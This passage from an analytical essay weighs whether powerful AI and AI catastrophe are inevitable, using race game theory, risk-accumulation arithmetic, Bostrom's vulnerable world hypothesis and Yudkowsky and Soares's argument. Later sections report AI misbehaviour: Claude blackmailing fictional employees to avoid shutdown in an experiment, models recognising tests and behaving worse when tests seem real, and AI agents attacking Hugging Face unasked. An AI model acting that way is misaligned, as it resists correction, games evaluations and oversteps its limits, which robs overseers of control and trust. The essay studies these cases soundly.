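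The competition argument requires only two capable rivals who distrust each other, so the fact that there are few contenders doesn't refute it. Having few contenders does make an agreement easier to reach and enforce, though. Their number would probably grow as training got cheaper, and an agreement that began with two governments would then have to bring in others or prevent them from catching up.

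### Two games

Suppose two equally capable states each decide whether to slow down or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to the state making the choice. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 5 or 3 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 5, the state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 4 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people usually have in mind when they say that competition makes powerful AI inevitable.

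If racing alone is worth only 3, a state still does best to race if its rival races, but it does best to slow if its rival slows. Neither state therefore gains by switching alone when both slow or when both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag if they cooperate but are tempted to go off alone after a hare. Let *p* be the chance that the rival slows. Slowing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so slowing is better if *p* exceeds 2/3.

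Expectations matter so much in a stag hunt that talk can change the outcome. A state that puts the chance of its rival slowing at 70 percent should slow. If a year of speeches about winning the AI race lowers that estimate to 60 percent, the state should race, even if nothing else has changed. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh have written about the rhetoric of an AI race as a risk in its own right. This example supports their concern if the game is a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the speeches would make no difference.

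So a great deal depends on whether a state does better by getting powerful AI first while its rival holds back than it would if both held back. One reason to think it does worse is that the winner might lose control of what it has built. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well, but that whenever anyone races there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster worth −15 to both states. Racing alone is then worth 3 on average. The risk of disaster also lowers the average payoff to 0.3 for a mutual race and to −1.5 for a state that slows alone. This turns the game into a stag hunt, in which a state does better by slowing if the chance that its rival slows is above about 64 percent.

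A worse disaster lowers that threshold further, but never to zero as long as one racer is enough to cause it. If the rival is going to risk everyone's life anyway, joining the race adds little danger and might bring victory, so people who sincerely fear AI can still race to build it.

### Which game is real?

Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept two assumptions made by advocates of an American race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and want above all to survive. On those assumptions, they argue, a rival that sees such a weapon coming has reason to attack the data centers before it is finished. A system able to overpower every army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it, and they would have developed it in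 a hurry. Even a system that obeyed would give the few people in charge of it the means to take over their own country, although the race is meant to protect democracy.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their argument with a game in which mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and restraint alone 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. But they chose the numbers to show the structure of the game, and nobody has measured the real payoffs. Their argument is also aimed at people who expect powerful AI to give a decisive advantage. A government that expected it to add several points to economic growth, but not to lead to a coup or a preemptive strike, could accept every step of the argument and still race.

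Advocates of racing can point to what rivals are doing. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute answered a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence by citing Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute argued that a unilateral American pause would give China an enormous advantage. This is a good argument against a unilateral pause, but it doesn't show which of the two games the states are in, because a state that expects its rival to race will race in both.

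Roussel and colleagues try to work out how bad a loss of control would have to look before restraint became rational. In their model, a state that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent risk of a disaster that harms both states. A state that pauses causes no disaster if it wins, but it is still exposed to one if its rival races and wins. They measure the cost of disaster against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. For two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas give three ranges:

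- If the disaster costs less than about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, as in the stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

On these figures, a government should stop unilaterally if it regards human extinction as even ten times as bad as winning is good. The thresholds fall if losing is less terrible, to about 0.8 and 5.9 when a safe loser keeps 30 percent of the prize. They also fall when the technology is more uncertain, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins.

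A state confident in its lead may want to pause, while one that is behind may see racing as its only chance to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency. Any agreement would have to offer the weaker state something, perhaps a share of the benefits, because it finds a safe second place hard to accept.

The thresholds are less exact than they look. Roussel and colleagues took the 15 percent from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. They treat each state as one rational player, and concede that a party facing an election every four years may decide differently. They also expect that adding more states would leave less room for a pause. As evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, they cite opinion polls, open letters, new safety institutes and the declaration that 28 countries signed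 at Bletchley Park in 2023. All of that is compatible with a government that worries about AI but would give up nothing to slow it. One of the team, Anthony Aguirre, argues for hard limits in *Keep the Future Human*, so unsurprisingly they looked for conditions under which a moratorium works. The conditions they found are enough to show that rivalry alone doesn't make a race inevitable.

Both games above assume that the rival's decision doesn't depend on one's own. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, rejects that assumption, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, slowing can be the better choice even with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the rival slows with a probability of 80 percent if it sees the first state slow, but only 20 percent if it sees the first state race. Slowing is then worth 3.2 on average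 and racing 2.6. This reasoning works only if the rival can see what the first state does and has time to respond, so it would fail in a race that was both secret and short.

### What verification changes

Verification lets each side check whether the other is keeping an agreement. It makes cheating visible, so a side that cheats can expect the other to start racing too. Katzke and Futerman point out that it does this without changing the payoffs of the game.

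Suppose the states in the prisoner's dilemma have agreed to slow down, and each gets 4 if both keep the agreement. A state that cheats undetected races alone and gets 5, but if inspectors catch it early enough, its rival also races and both get 2. Cheating is better than keeping the agreement only if the chance of being caught in time is below one in three. So even in this less favorable game, fairly unreliable inspections could sustain an agreement. But they have to detect cheating while the rival can still catch up. If a secret project can reach a decisive lead in a few weeks, inspections twice a year are too infrequent.

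In a stag hunt, inspections also reassure each side about the other's intentions. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if the United States builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the leaders consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control, they will build it, because 10 is less than 20. But if inspections cut the chance that China will build it to 5 percent, the same leaders, with the same selfish priorities, should hold back.

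Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare, even though weapons are so expensive, because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes secrets that an enemy could use. The problem is worst for technologies that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones and are used throughout the economy and the military. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that AI in general fits this description, and they expect arms control covering all of it to fail. They are hopeful about arms control for superintelligence alone. They think a project to build it would need the very largest data centers and specialized chips, which inspectors could distinguish from ordinary commercial AI, and that states could keep military systems elsewhere.

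That hope depends on the hardware. They acknowledge that the task would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required. The claim that no developer can bind the others therefore depends partly on engineering. It could become more or less accurate over the next few years, depending partly on how governments track chips.

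### What happens if they race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how dangerous a race would be. In its simple model, several teams compete to finish the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 minus its "enmity" *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

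Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth its safety level *s* times the enmity *e*. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1. Safety is therefore lower when there are more teams or more enmity. It is also lower when μ is smaller, because cutting corners is more tempting when skill matters less.

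Here is the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, worked out from their formulas:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams greatly increase the risk here. Halving the enmity greatly reduces it, from 60 percent to 20 percent with five ignorant teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study one way of softening competition, in which companies promise to give away much of any enormous profit.

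Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger rises when teams have more information about capabilities. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front, whereas a team that knows nothing can't react to its rivals. More teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams cut precautions in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

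Inspectors can verify an agreement to stop without revealing the kind of information that increases the danger in the model. They need to confirm that a rival has not started a forbidden training run, and they can do this without reporting how good its researchers are. Designing inspections to conceal that information would also ease the worry about military secrets.

*Racing to the precipice*, which people sometimes cite as proof that competition leads to disaster, makes assumptions too narrow to prove that. The teams move once, are equally hostile to each other, and can't make agreements, and the modeler chooses the values for skill and enmity. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that trust, joint projects and agreements could move the teams away from the dangerous outcome. More important for the question of inevitability, the model begins after every team has decided to race, and none can decline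 to build. Some team therefore always wins, and the model can't be evidence that the teams had to race.

### How much determinism survives

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where the water eventually reaches the bottom despite any barriers people put up. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply, accepts much of this and calls technological determinism "obviously correct" in its moderate form. Societies that grow rice must share irrigation and agree on when to drain the fields, while a family can grow wheat by itself, so the two crops tend to produce different habits of cooperation. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less than governments funded by taxes on work. Anyone who knows how a society produces its wealth can predict much about how it treats its people.

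This is a reasonable position, and critics of inevitability can accept it without weakening their case. It even makes the outlook for AI more worrying. If rulers treat people well partly because they need their labor, machines that replace that labor remove one reason to treat people well. The writer bases this fear on the same determinism that makes Barnett and colleagues optimistic.

But competitive pressure can take a very long time to change a society, and it has not prevailed everywhere. The Amish still farm without much modern machinery, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. The writer's best example is the end of the British Empire, which was probably too expensive to last. The United States, Canada, Australia and India would all have become independent eventually. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while partition in India displaced millions of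 people and killed hundreds of thousands. A historian could correctly call independence inevitable and still think that how it happened mattered most to the people who lived through it.

The metaphor is also weak because people, unlike streams, can sometimes see where they are heading and agree on where to go. Their ability to do this has changed over the centuries, for example when they invented treaties and international inspectors. People who argue from competition treat that ability as fixed at a low level. Their argument describes a world of mutually suspicious rivals quite well, but the claim that the world must stay that way needs separate support, which stories about inventors racing each other to the patent office don't provide.

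Drago wants to use this freedom to change which kind of AI comes first, and he takes renewable energy as his model. Fossil fuels once had no affordable substitute, so governments subsidized solar and wind power until they could compete. He hopes that investors and engineers will do the same for AI that assists workers, before AI that replaces workers takes over the market. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is trying to build AI systems that each serve one person. The comparison is less of a problem for Barnett and colleagues than he suggests, since they already say that restraint is easy where good substitutes exist. His strategy builds on that point, because a good enough substitute would weaken the pressure to build the dangerous version. AI assistants may not stay competitive with full replacements, and Drago says he can't guarantee that they will.

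He also argues that Mechanize's recruiting contradicts its claim of inevitability, because nobody needs to hire engineers for something that will happen regardless. But Barnett and colleagues claim that people can hasten full automation, which would be a good reason to hire. They still need to show that haste is desirable, and *Water Above the Ocean* makes its strongest objection on this point. Its writer doesn't want the United States to stop AI development unilaterally, and recognizes that slower progress would mean more deaths, for example if unions delay self-driving cars. But going faster also leaves less time to prepare for engineered plagues and cyberattacks. Barnett and colleagues devote two short paragraphs to the benefits of full automation and mention that it has downsides, but never estimate them.

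## The argument that catastrophe is only a matter of time

Competition may make it likely that someone will build powerful AI, but that doesn't mean disaster will follow. Many people argue more simply that even if a catastrophe is unlikely in any one year, the risk returns every year, so one will eventually happen.

### How yearly risks accumulate

If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for two years is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 years is therefore about 63 percent. Over 500 years it is above 99 percent, and it keeps getting closer to certainty as more years pass.

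The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the risk staying at 1 percent. Suppose instead that the risk is 1 percent a year in the first decade, half that in the second, half again in the third, and so on. The chance of a catastrophe over the whole of the future is then only about 18 percent, and more than half of that falls in the first ten years. Other patterns give other results:

| Yearly risk | Chance within 100 years | Chance ever |
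|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% every year | 1% | 100% |
| 1 in 100, then 1 in 101, then 1 in 102, and so on | 50% | 100% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 18% | 18% |
| 1% for 20 years, then none | 18% | 18% |

If *p*₁ is the risk in the first year, *p*₂ is the risk in the second year given that nothing went wrong in the first, and so on, then the chance of surviving forever is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…. As long as no single year is certain to be fatal, this product shrinks to zero if and only if the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … grows without limit. For small risks, 1 − *p* is close to e^(−*p*), so the product is close to e raised to minus the sum. When the risk halves every decade, the yearly risks add up to 0.2, and e^(−0.2) is about 0.82, which leaves an 18 percent chance of catastrophe.

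So people can get better at preventing disaster every year and still be certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually. This happens in the third row of the table, where the annual risk falls toward zero, but too slowly. Even if a catastrophe is certain in the long run, a government can learn very little from that about this century. At a constant risk of 0.01 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe takes almost 7,000 years to reach one half.

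In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their systems, and that good choices can make it very small, though never zero. A risk that stays above zero forever can still add up to only 18 percent, for example, if it keeps falling fast enough. But if the risk is small and constant, the accumulation argument still applies over a long enough period, unless the risk eventually ends.

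### Snow's certainty

In December 1960, the British physicist and novelist C. P. Snow told a meeting of American scientists that unless the nuclear powers accepted limits on their weapons, China and several other states would have bombs within six years and some of those bombs would go off within ten. He called this a certainty. He reasoned statistically that if enough states made enough bombs, accident, folly or madness would eventually set some of them off.

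China tested its first bomb in 1964, well within his deadline. But nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and no accident has set one off. Mueller, a political scientist who thinks people worry too much about nuclear weapons, cites the prediction as one of many worst cases that never came true.

As Snow's defenders can point out, his prediction applied only if governments did not accept the limits he asked for. But governments accepted those limits only partly, at best. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, but they kept testing underground, and the world's stock of warheads nearly doubled during the 1960s.

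Snow's general point about accident and madness was reasonable, but he was wrong to move from "eventually" to "within ten years". For an event to have a 99 percent chance of happening within a decade, its yearly chance must be about 37 percent, and Snow had no evidence for a figure near that. He did give a date, so people could find out that he was wrong, but a prediction that AI catastrophe is only a matter of time can never be shown wrong if it gives no date.

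One history without a catastrophe can't show that the risk was small, so it doesn't prove that such warnings are alarmist. If the yearly chance of a nuclear explosion in war had been 5 percent, the world would have had less than a 2 percent chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without one, so a risk that high is hard to believe. But the chance of avoiding one would have been 44 percent at a yearly risk of 1 percent, and 92 percent at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. Someone who started out thinking yearly risks of 1 percent and 0.1 percent equally likely should now consider the lower one only about twice as likely as the higher.

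The record may be even less informative about catastrophes that kill everyone. No generation can find a human extinction in its past, because people can only look back on a history that humanity survived. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence.

The record for AI is also much shorter. About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT, and nobody has used a chatbot to kill millions of people. Even if the chance of such an attack had been 10 percent every year, the chance of four years without one would have been about two in three. The models of 2022 could also do so little that their record provides almost no evidence about the models of 2027.

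### Why the risk of catastrophic misuse could rise

A few governments control the dangerous materials used in nuclear weapons, whereas a growing number of people use AI systems that keep getting more capable. Both the number of attempts at mass harm and the chance that each succeeds could therefore rise.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose ten groups try to cause mass death each year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The yearly risk is about 0.1 percent, or about 5 percent over 50 years. If AI triples both the number of attempts and each group's chance of success, the yearly risk is nine times as high and the 50-year risk is about 36 percent. If better defenses then make each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the 50-year risk falls to about 4 percent.

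Amodei thinks the main protection against a deliberate plague so far has been that people with the training to cause one usually have careers and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loners who might want to cause one lack the skill. He fears that AI will give such loners an expert's skill. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that language models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

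These measurements show how much help a model can give, but not how many people will ask for it. Amodei considers this gap the best objection to his view. Killers who want a quick, spectacular attack may not have the patience for months of laboratory work, and they may not want a weapon that could infect them too. He thinks this is weak protection, because terrorists have been patient before and the motive "only has to materialize once." Still, he thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. He expects the risk of a major attack to be serious when added up over millions of people and a few years, which is a strong reason for precautions but well short of certainty.

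Published models are especially hard to control. A company that runs a model on its own computers can improve the safeguards, ban a user or shut the model down. Once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can't recall those copies. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in an assessment of threats up to 2027 that capable open models probably make it easier to build AI tools for both attack and defense.

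The danger from a released model might peak and then decline, even though its developer can't recall it. People can add tools to an old model and train it further, but the abilities they start from are fixed, while defenses such as vaccines, screening and software can improve. The total danger from all releases would keep rising only if new ones added danger faster than defenses removed it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

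Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the most careful version of the idea that technology will eventually destroy its makers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than wise policy.

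To show what one might look like, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make nuclear bombs from ordinary household materials. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would make the same discovery. In his optimistic version, several cities burn, governments confiscate the materials, and police execute on the spot anyone who has them. Real nuclear bombs require material that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew this before doing the physics.

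The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that are very likely to devastate civilization, "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition." By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

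- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

The hypothesis is conditional, which readers miss if they drop the "unless" clause. Bostrom writes that it does not imply that civilization is doomed. He also considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Vulnerabilities can also close, for example when someone invents an affordable protection. In terms of the table above, a vulnerable world might face a high yearly risk for 20 years and then a low one.

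Bostrom says that it would take extraordinary changes in policing or global government to prevent the devastation. Without this claim, the clause might make the hypothesis empty, since almost any disaster is likely unless someone prevents it. The hypothesis would be false if cheap vaccines and better software were enough to keep people safe at every level of technology. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and he warns about the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. Surveillance strong enough to catch every would-be mass murderer would also be useful to a dictator, and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow might be a catastrophe too.

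### How well do defenses work?

Cyberattacks provide the best evidence, because AI has already changed them and defenders keep records. In November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap, capable models with software that lets AI carry out much of an intrusion by itself. Security companies were tracking the same rise (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

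Although the number of attacks rose sharply, the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, only faster and more cheaply. The agency concluded that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and organizations have known about these ordinary precautions for years. This counts against the view that more capable attackers must eventually win.

Defenders won't necessarily prevent every attack they can, though. Many organizations have neglected those precautions for years, and AI now finds in minutes a mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC's finding therefore applies to the best-effort forecast, and the default forecast looks worse. The agency also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. It can count only the attacks that someone has noticed. Attacks are fairly easy to notice at present because the tools produce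 a lot of detectable activity, but the tools' makers may learn to hide it.

A week later, the agency published a more worrying assessment, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The two assessments are compatible, because the November one described what criminals had done with the tools they had, while the December one described what the best models could do in tests. If criminals get models that good, ordinary precautions may stop a smaller share of attacks. In December the agency advised organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to repair flaws within hours, a much higher standard than most meet today.

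All of this evidence is about common misuse, and none of these attacks came close to devastating a civilization. A good defense against hackers also doesn't protect anyone from a virus that infects people. Amodei is more hopeful about computer security than about biology because software companies can repair a flaw before most attackers find it, whereas a disease spreads by itself and doctors then have to organize vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people.

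In biology he therefore puts most weight on prevention. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that check a model's answers and block those that would help someone make a biological weapon. For some models, the classifiers account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of answering users. He thinks people can trick any model into misbehaving, so the classifiers serve as a second line of defense. If three barriers each stop 90 percent of attempts, one attempt in a thousand gets through when they fail independently, but one in ten gets through when whatever defeats one barrier defeats them all.

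Some other companies use classifiers, but when Amodei wrote in January 2026, nothing required them to, and he worried that companies would drop them to save money. US federal law also didn't require companies that make custom DNA to check orders for parts of dangerous pathogens. A law requiring either precaution would be an ordinary measure by Bostrom's standards, far from a world government. Until governments try such measures, nobody can say that the catastrophe they are meant to prevent is inevitable.

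### If anyone builds it

The best-known argument about loss of control concerns a single event and has little to do with accumulation. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, every person on Earth will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from the way developers make AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, rather than writing it line by line, and they don't know what most of the numbers do. This process selects for good behavior during training, which many different aims could produce. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with evolution, which favored ancestors who had many children, yet produced a species that invented contraception.

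They argue that a superintelligence with aims even slightly different from ours would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and a reason to stop people from interfering. They also argue that it would win such a conflict, and that we can predict this without knowing how, just as a person playing a strong chess program can predict the result but not the program's moves. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but in this case the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

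The "if" in the title matters because Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that someone will build a superintelligence. Like the rest of MIRI, they think governments can still agree to prevent it.

Yudkowsky had sounded much closer to fatalism on April 1, 2022, when he announced in a post that MIRI had adopted a strategy of "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve AI alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should aim to die with more dignity than they otherwise would. He measured dignity by the odds of survival on a logarithmic scale, so raising the odds from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 adds as much dignity as raising them from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100.

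The post's date made some readers wonder whether Yudkowsky meant it. If he did, he thought doom was very likely even with the best effort, which is about as close to calling it inevitable as a probability estimate can come. But he also used a unit for how much an action helps, which a fatalist would not need, and he explicitly rejected the idea that people should accept death and stop fighting. The post focuses on researchers' failure to find a technical solution, while the hope in the book is that governments will act, since they could prevent the disaster without one.

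### Argument or proof?

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei disputes the closely related argument that AI trained on a great variety of tasks will learn to seek power, because power is useful for nearly all of them, and will eventually take it from us. He replies that this mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often tidy stories about these systems turn out to be wrong, especially stories about what a system will carry over from millions of training environments to the real world. He also calls the belief in inevitable doom quasi-religious, but his case doesn't depend on that.

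His main example is the assumption that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are messier than that. They absorb a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text, and later training seems mostly to select among these characters rather than create a new goal from nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer to part of this. They expect a superintelligence to have complicated and strange preferences rather than a single tidy goal. Nobody can predict these preferences from how the AI is trained, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this unpredictability supports their conclusion and shouldn't reassure us. A person who buys a lottery ticket can't predict the winning numbers but can be confident of losing, because there are so many more ways to lose than to win. Similarly, they argue that only a tiny share of the aims an AI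 might acquire would leave room for human beings.

The comparison with a lottery is the weak point of this answer, because a lottery draws every ticket with equal probability and training doesn't draw equally from all possible aims. Training starts with an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then reward the behavior they like. If Amodei is right about humanlike characters, this process favors the small share of possible minds that people would want. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a system, like an actor, can imitate a kind person without being one. They can also reply that longer and harder training may replace the imitation with something else, and neither side can settle the disagreement by counting possible minds.

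Tests of existing models provide evidence for both sides. Amodei reports that in an experiment where Claude learned that fictional employees were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed them, and that models from other companies often did the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize some tests as tests, and when researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it treat tests as real use, it behaved worse. These results make it hard to believe that training reliably produces good character. But developers have also corrected some failures once they understood them, as one would expect if the problem were difficult but not hopeless.

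The strongest part of the book's case is the claim that people get only one try. Good behavior from a system that can't overpower anyone is weak evidence about a system that can, and Amodei agrees that new problems are especially likely to appear as AI goes from less to more powerful than humans. This is a good reason not to build a superintelligence based on today's tests. It doesn't establish that the first attempt will fail, because bad behavior in weaker systems is also an uncertain guide to what a stronger one will do. The book's argument can justify a high probability of disaster, and someone convinced by each step might make it very high, but certainty would require knowledge about the results of training that, according to the book, nobody has.

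In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. METR's findings on the incident, published the following month, are good evidence that AI systems can act together against their developers' intentions, but not that they inevitably will. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, noted that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he worried that a group with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe, and gave this as one of his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down.

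If the first superintelligence turned out to be safe, developers would presumably build more, and the risk could accumulate again. Ten systems that each carried an independent 5 percent risk of catastrophe would together carry a risk of about 40 percent. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. If so, later systems might be less dangerous than the first. But he points out that AI companies use similar training methods, so their systems may share hidden flaws. If all ten systems were safe or unsafe together, the total risk would stay near 5 percent, but the AI that people relied on for protection would fail along with the AI it was supposed to stop.

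## What trends, expert forecasts and a claimed impossibility proof show

The danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe arises only if someone builds a superintelligence. People who think that is bound to happen often point to trends. In 2021, Sam Altman wrote that "technological progress follows an exponential curve" and called the future it will bring "unstoppable", as Fisher and Severini recount. Forecasts and surveys have since produced many more estimates, but most concern when powerful AI will arrive rather than whether anyone could prevent it.

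### Extending the curve

In 1904, the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production doubled at regular intervals and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology as a whole. Fisher and Severini report that he later extended the law to human thought and calculated that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Adams reached the date, which looks impressive now, by extending a curve about coal, and nothing became infinite in 2025. A quantity that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite; it can do so on a particular date only if the doublings keep getting faster. If the first takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years, though in practice the coal or the money runs out first.

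METR measures the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is how long a software task can take people before agents' success rate falls to 50%. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, according to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). At that rate, AI would progress from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working month in about two and a half years. Forecasters still disagree about whether the doublings are speeding up. If the doubling time were four months, the same progress would take a year and a half.

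The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, built its first model on this measure. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how much the doublings should speed up, and their assumptions lead to vastly different dates.

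Kurzweil uses stacked S-curves to try to explain why growth continues after each technology runs out of room. He traces the pattern back to the Big Bang and expects the singularity in the mid-2040s. Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks the whole series may be the middle of one large S-curve. Early measurements can't settle this, because an S-curve far below its ceiling looks almost exactly like an exponential. At 1 percent of the ceiling, its proportional growth rate is still 99 percent of the exponential's. After another 6.6 of the original doubling times, it reaches half the ceiling, and its growth rate is half the exponential's. If the doubling time is seven months, that takes less than four years. A smooth trend therefore supports a forecast for the next year or two much better than one for 2045.

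People also control some of the causes of a trend. The time horizon grew while companies were increasing their computing power exponentially, and people had to approve the spending for this every year. According to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the growth in computing power arguably drove the trend.

### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

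The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve one of them by 2040. A quarter of the panel put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction. AI solved one about 13 years before the deadline. One event can't refute a forecast of 30 percent, but someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the group with the higher forecast at least 2.7 times as much as the other.

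Other doubts have also weakened. Fisher and Severini quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that AI will not outperform people where it has to learn from how people act. Citing the same work, they write that the expected snowball effect, in which AI keeps improving itself, may be illusory with current methods. The proof shows that AI can go beyond its human examples when a computer can check the answer. It is weaker evidence about management or design, where success is hard to measure, which is the kind of work Acemoglu was writing about.

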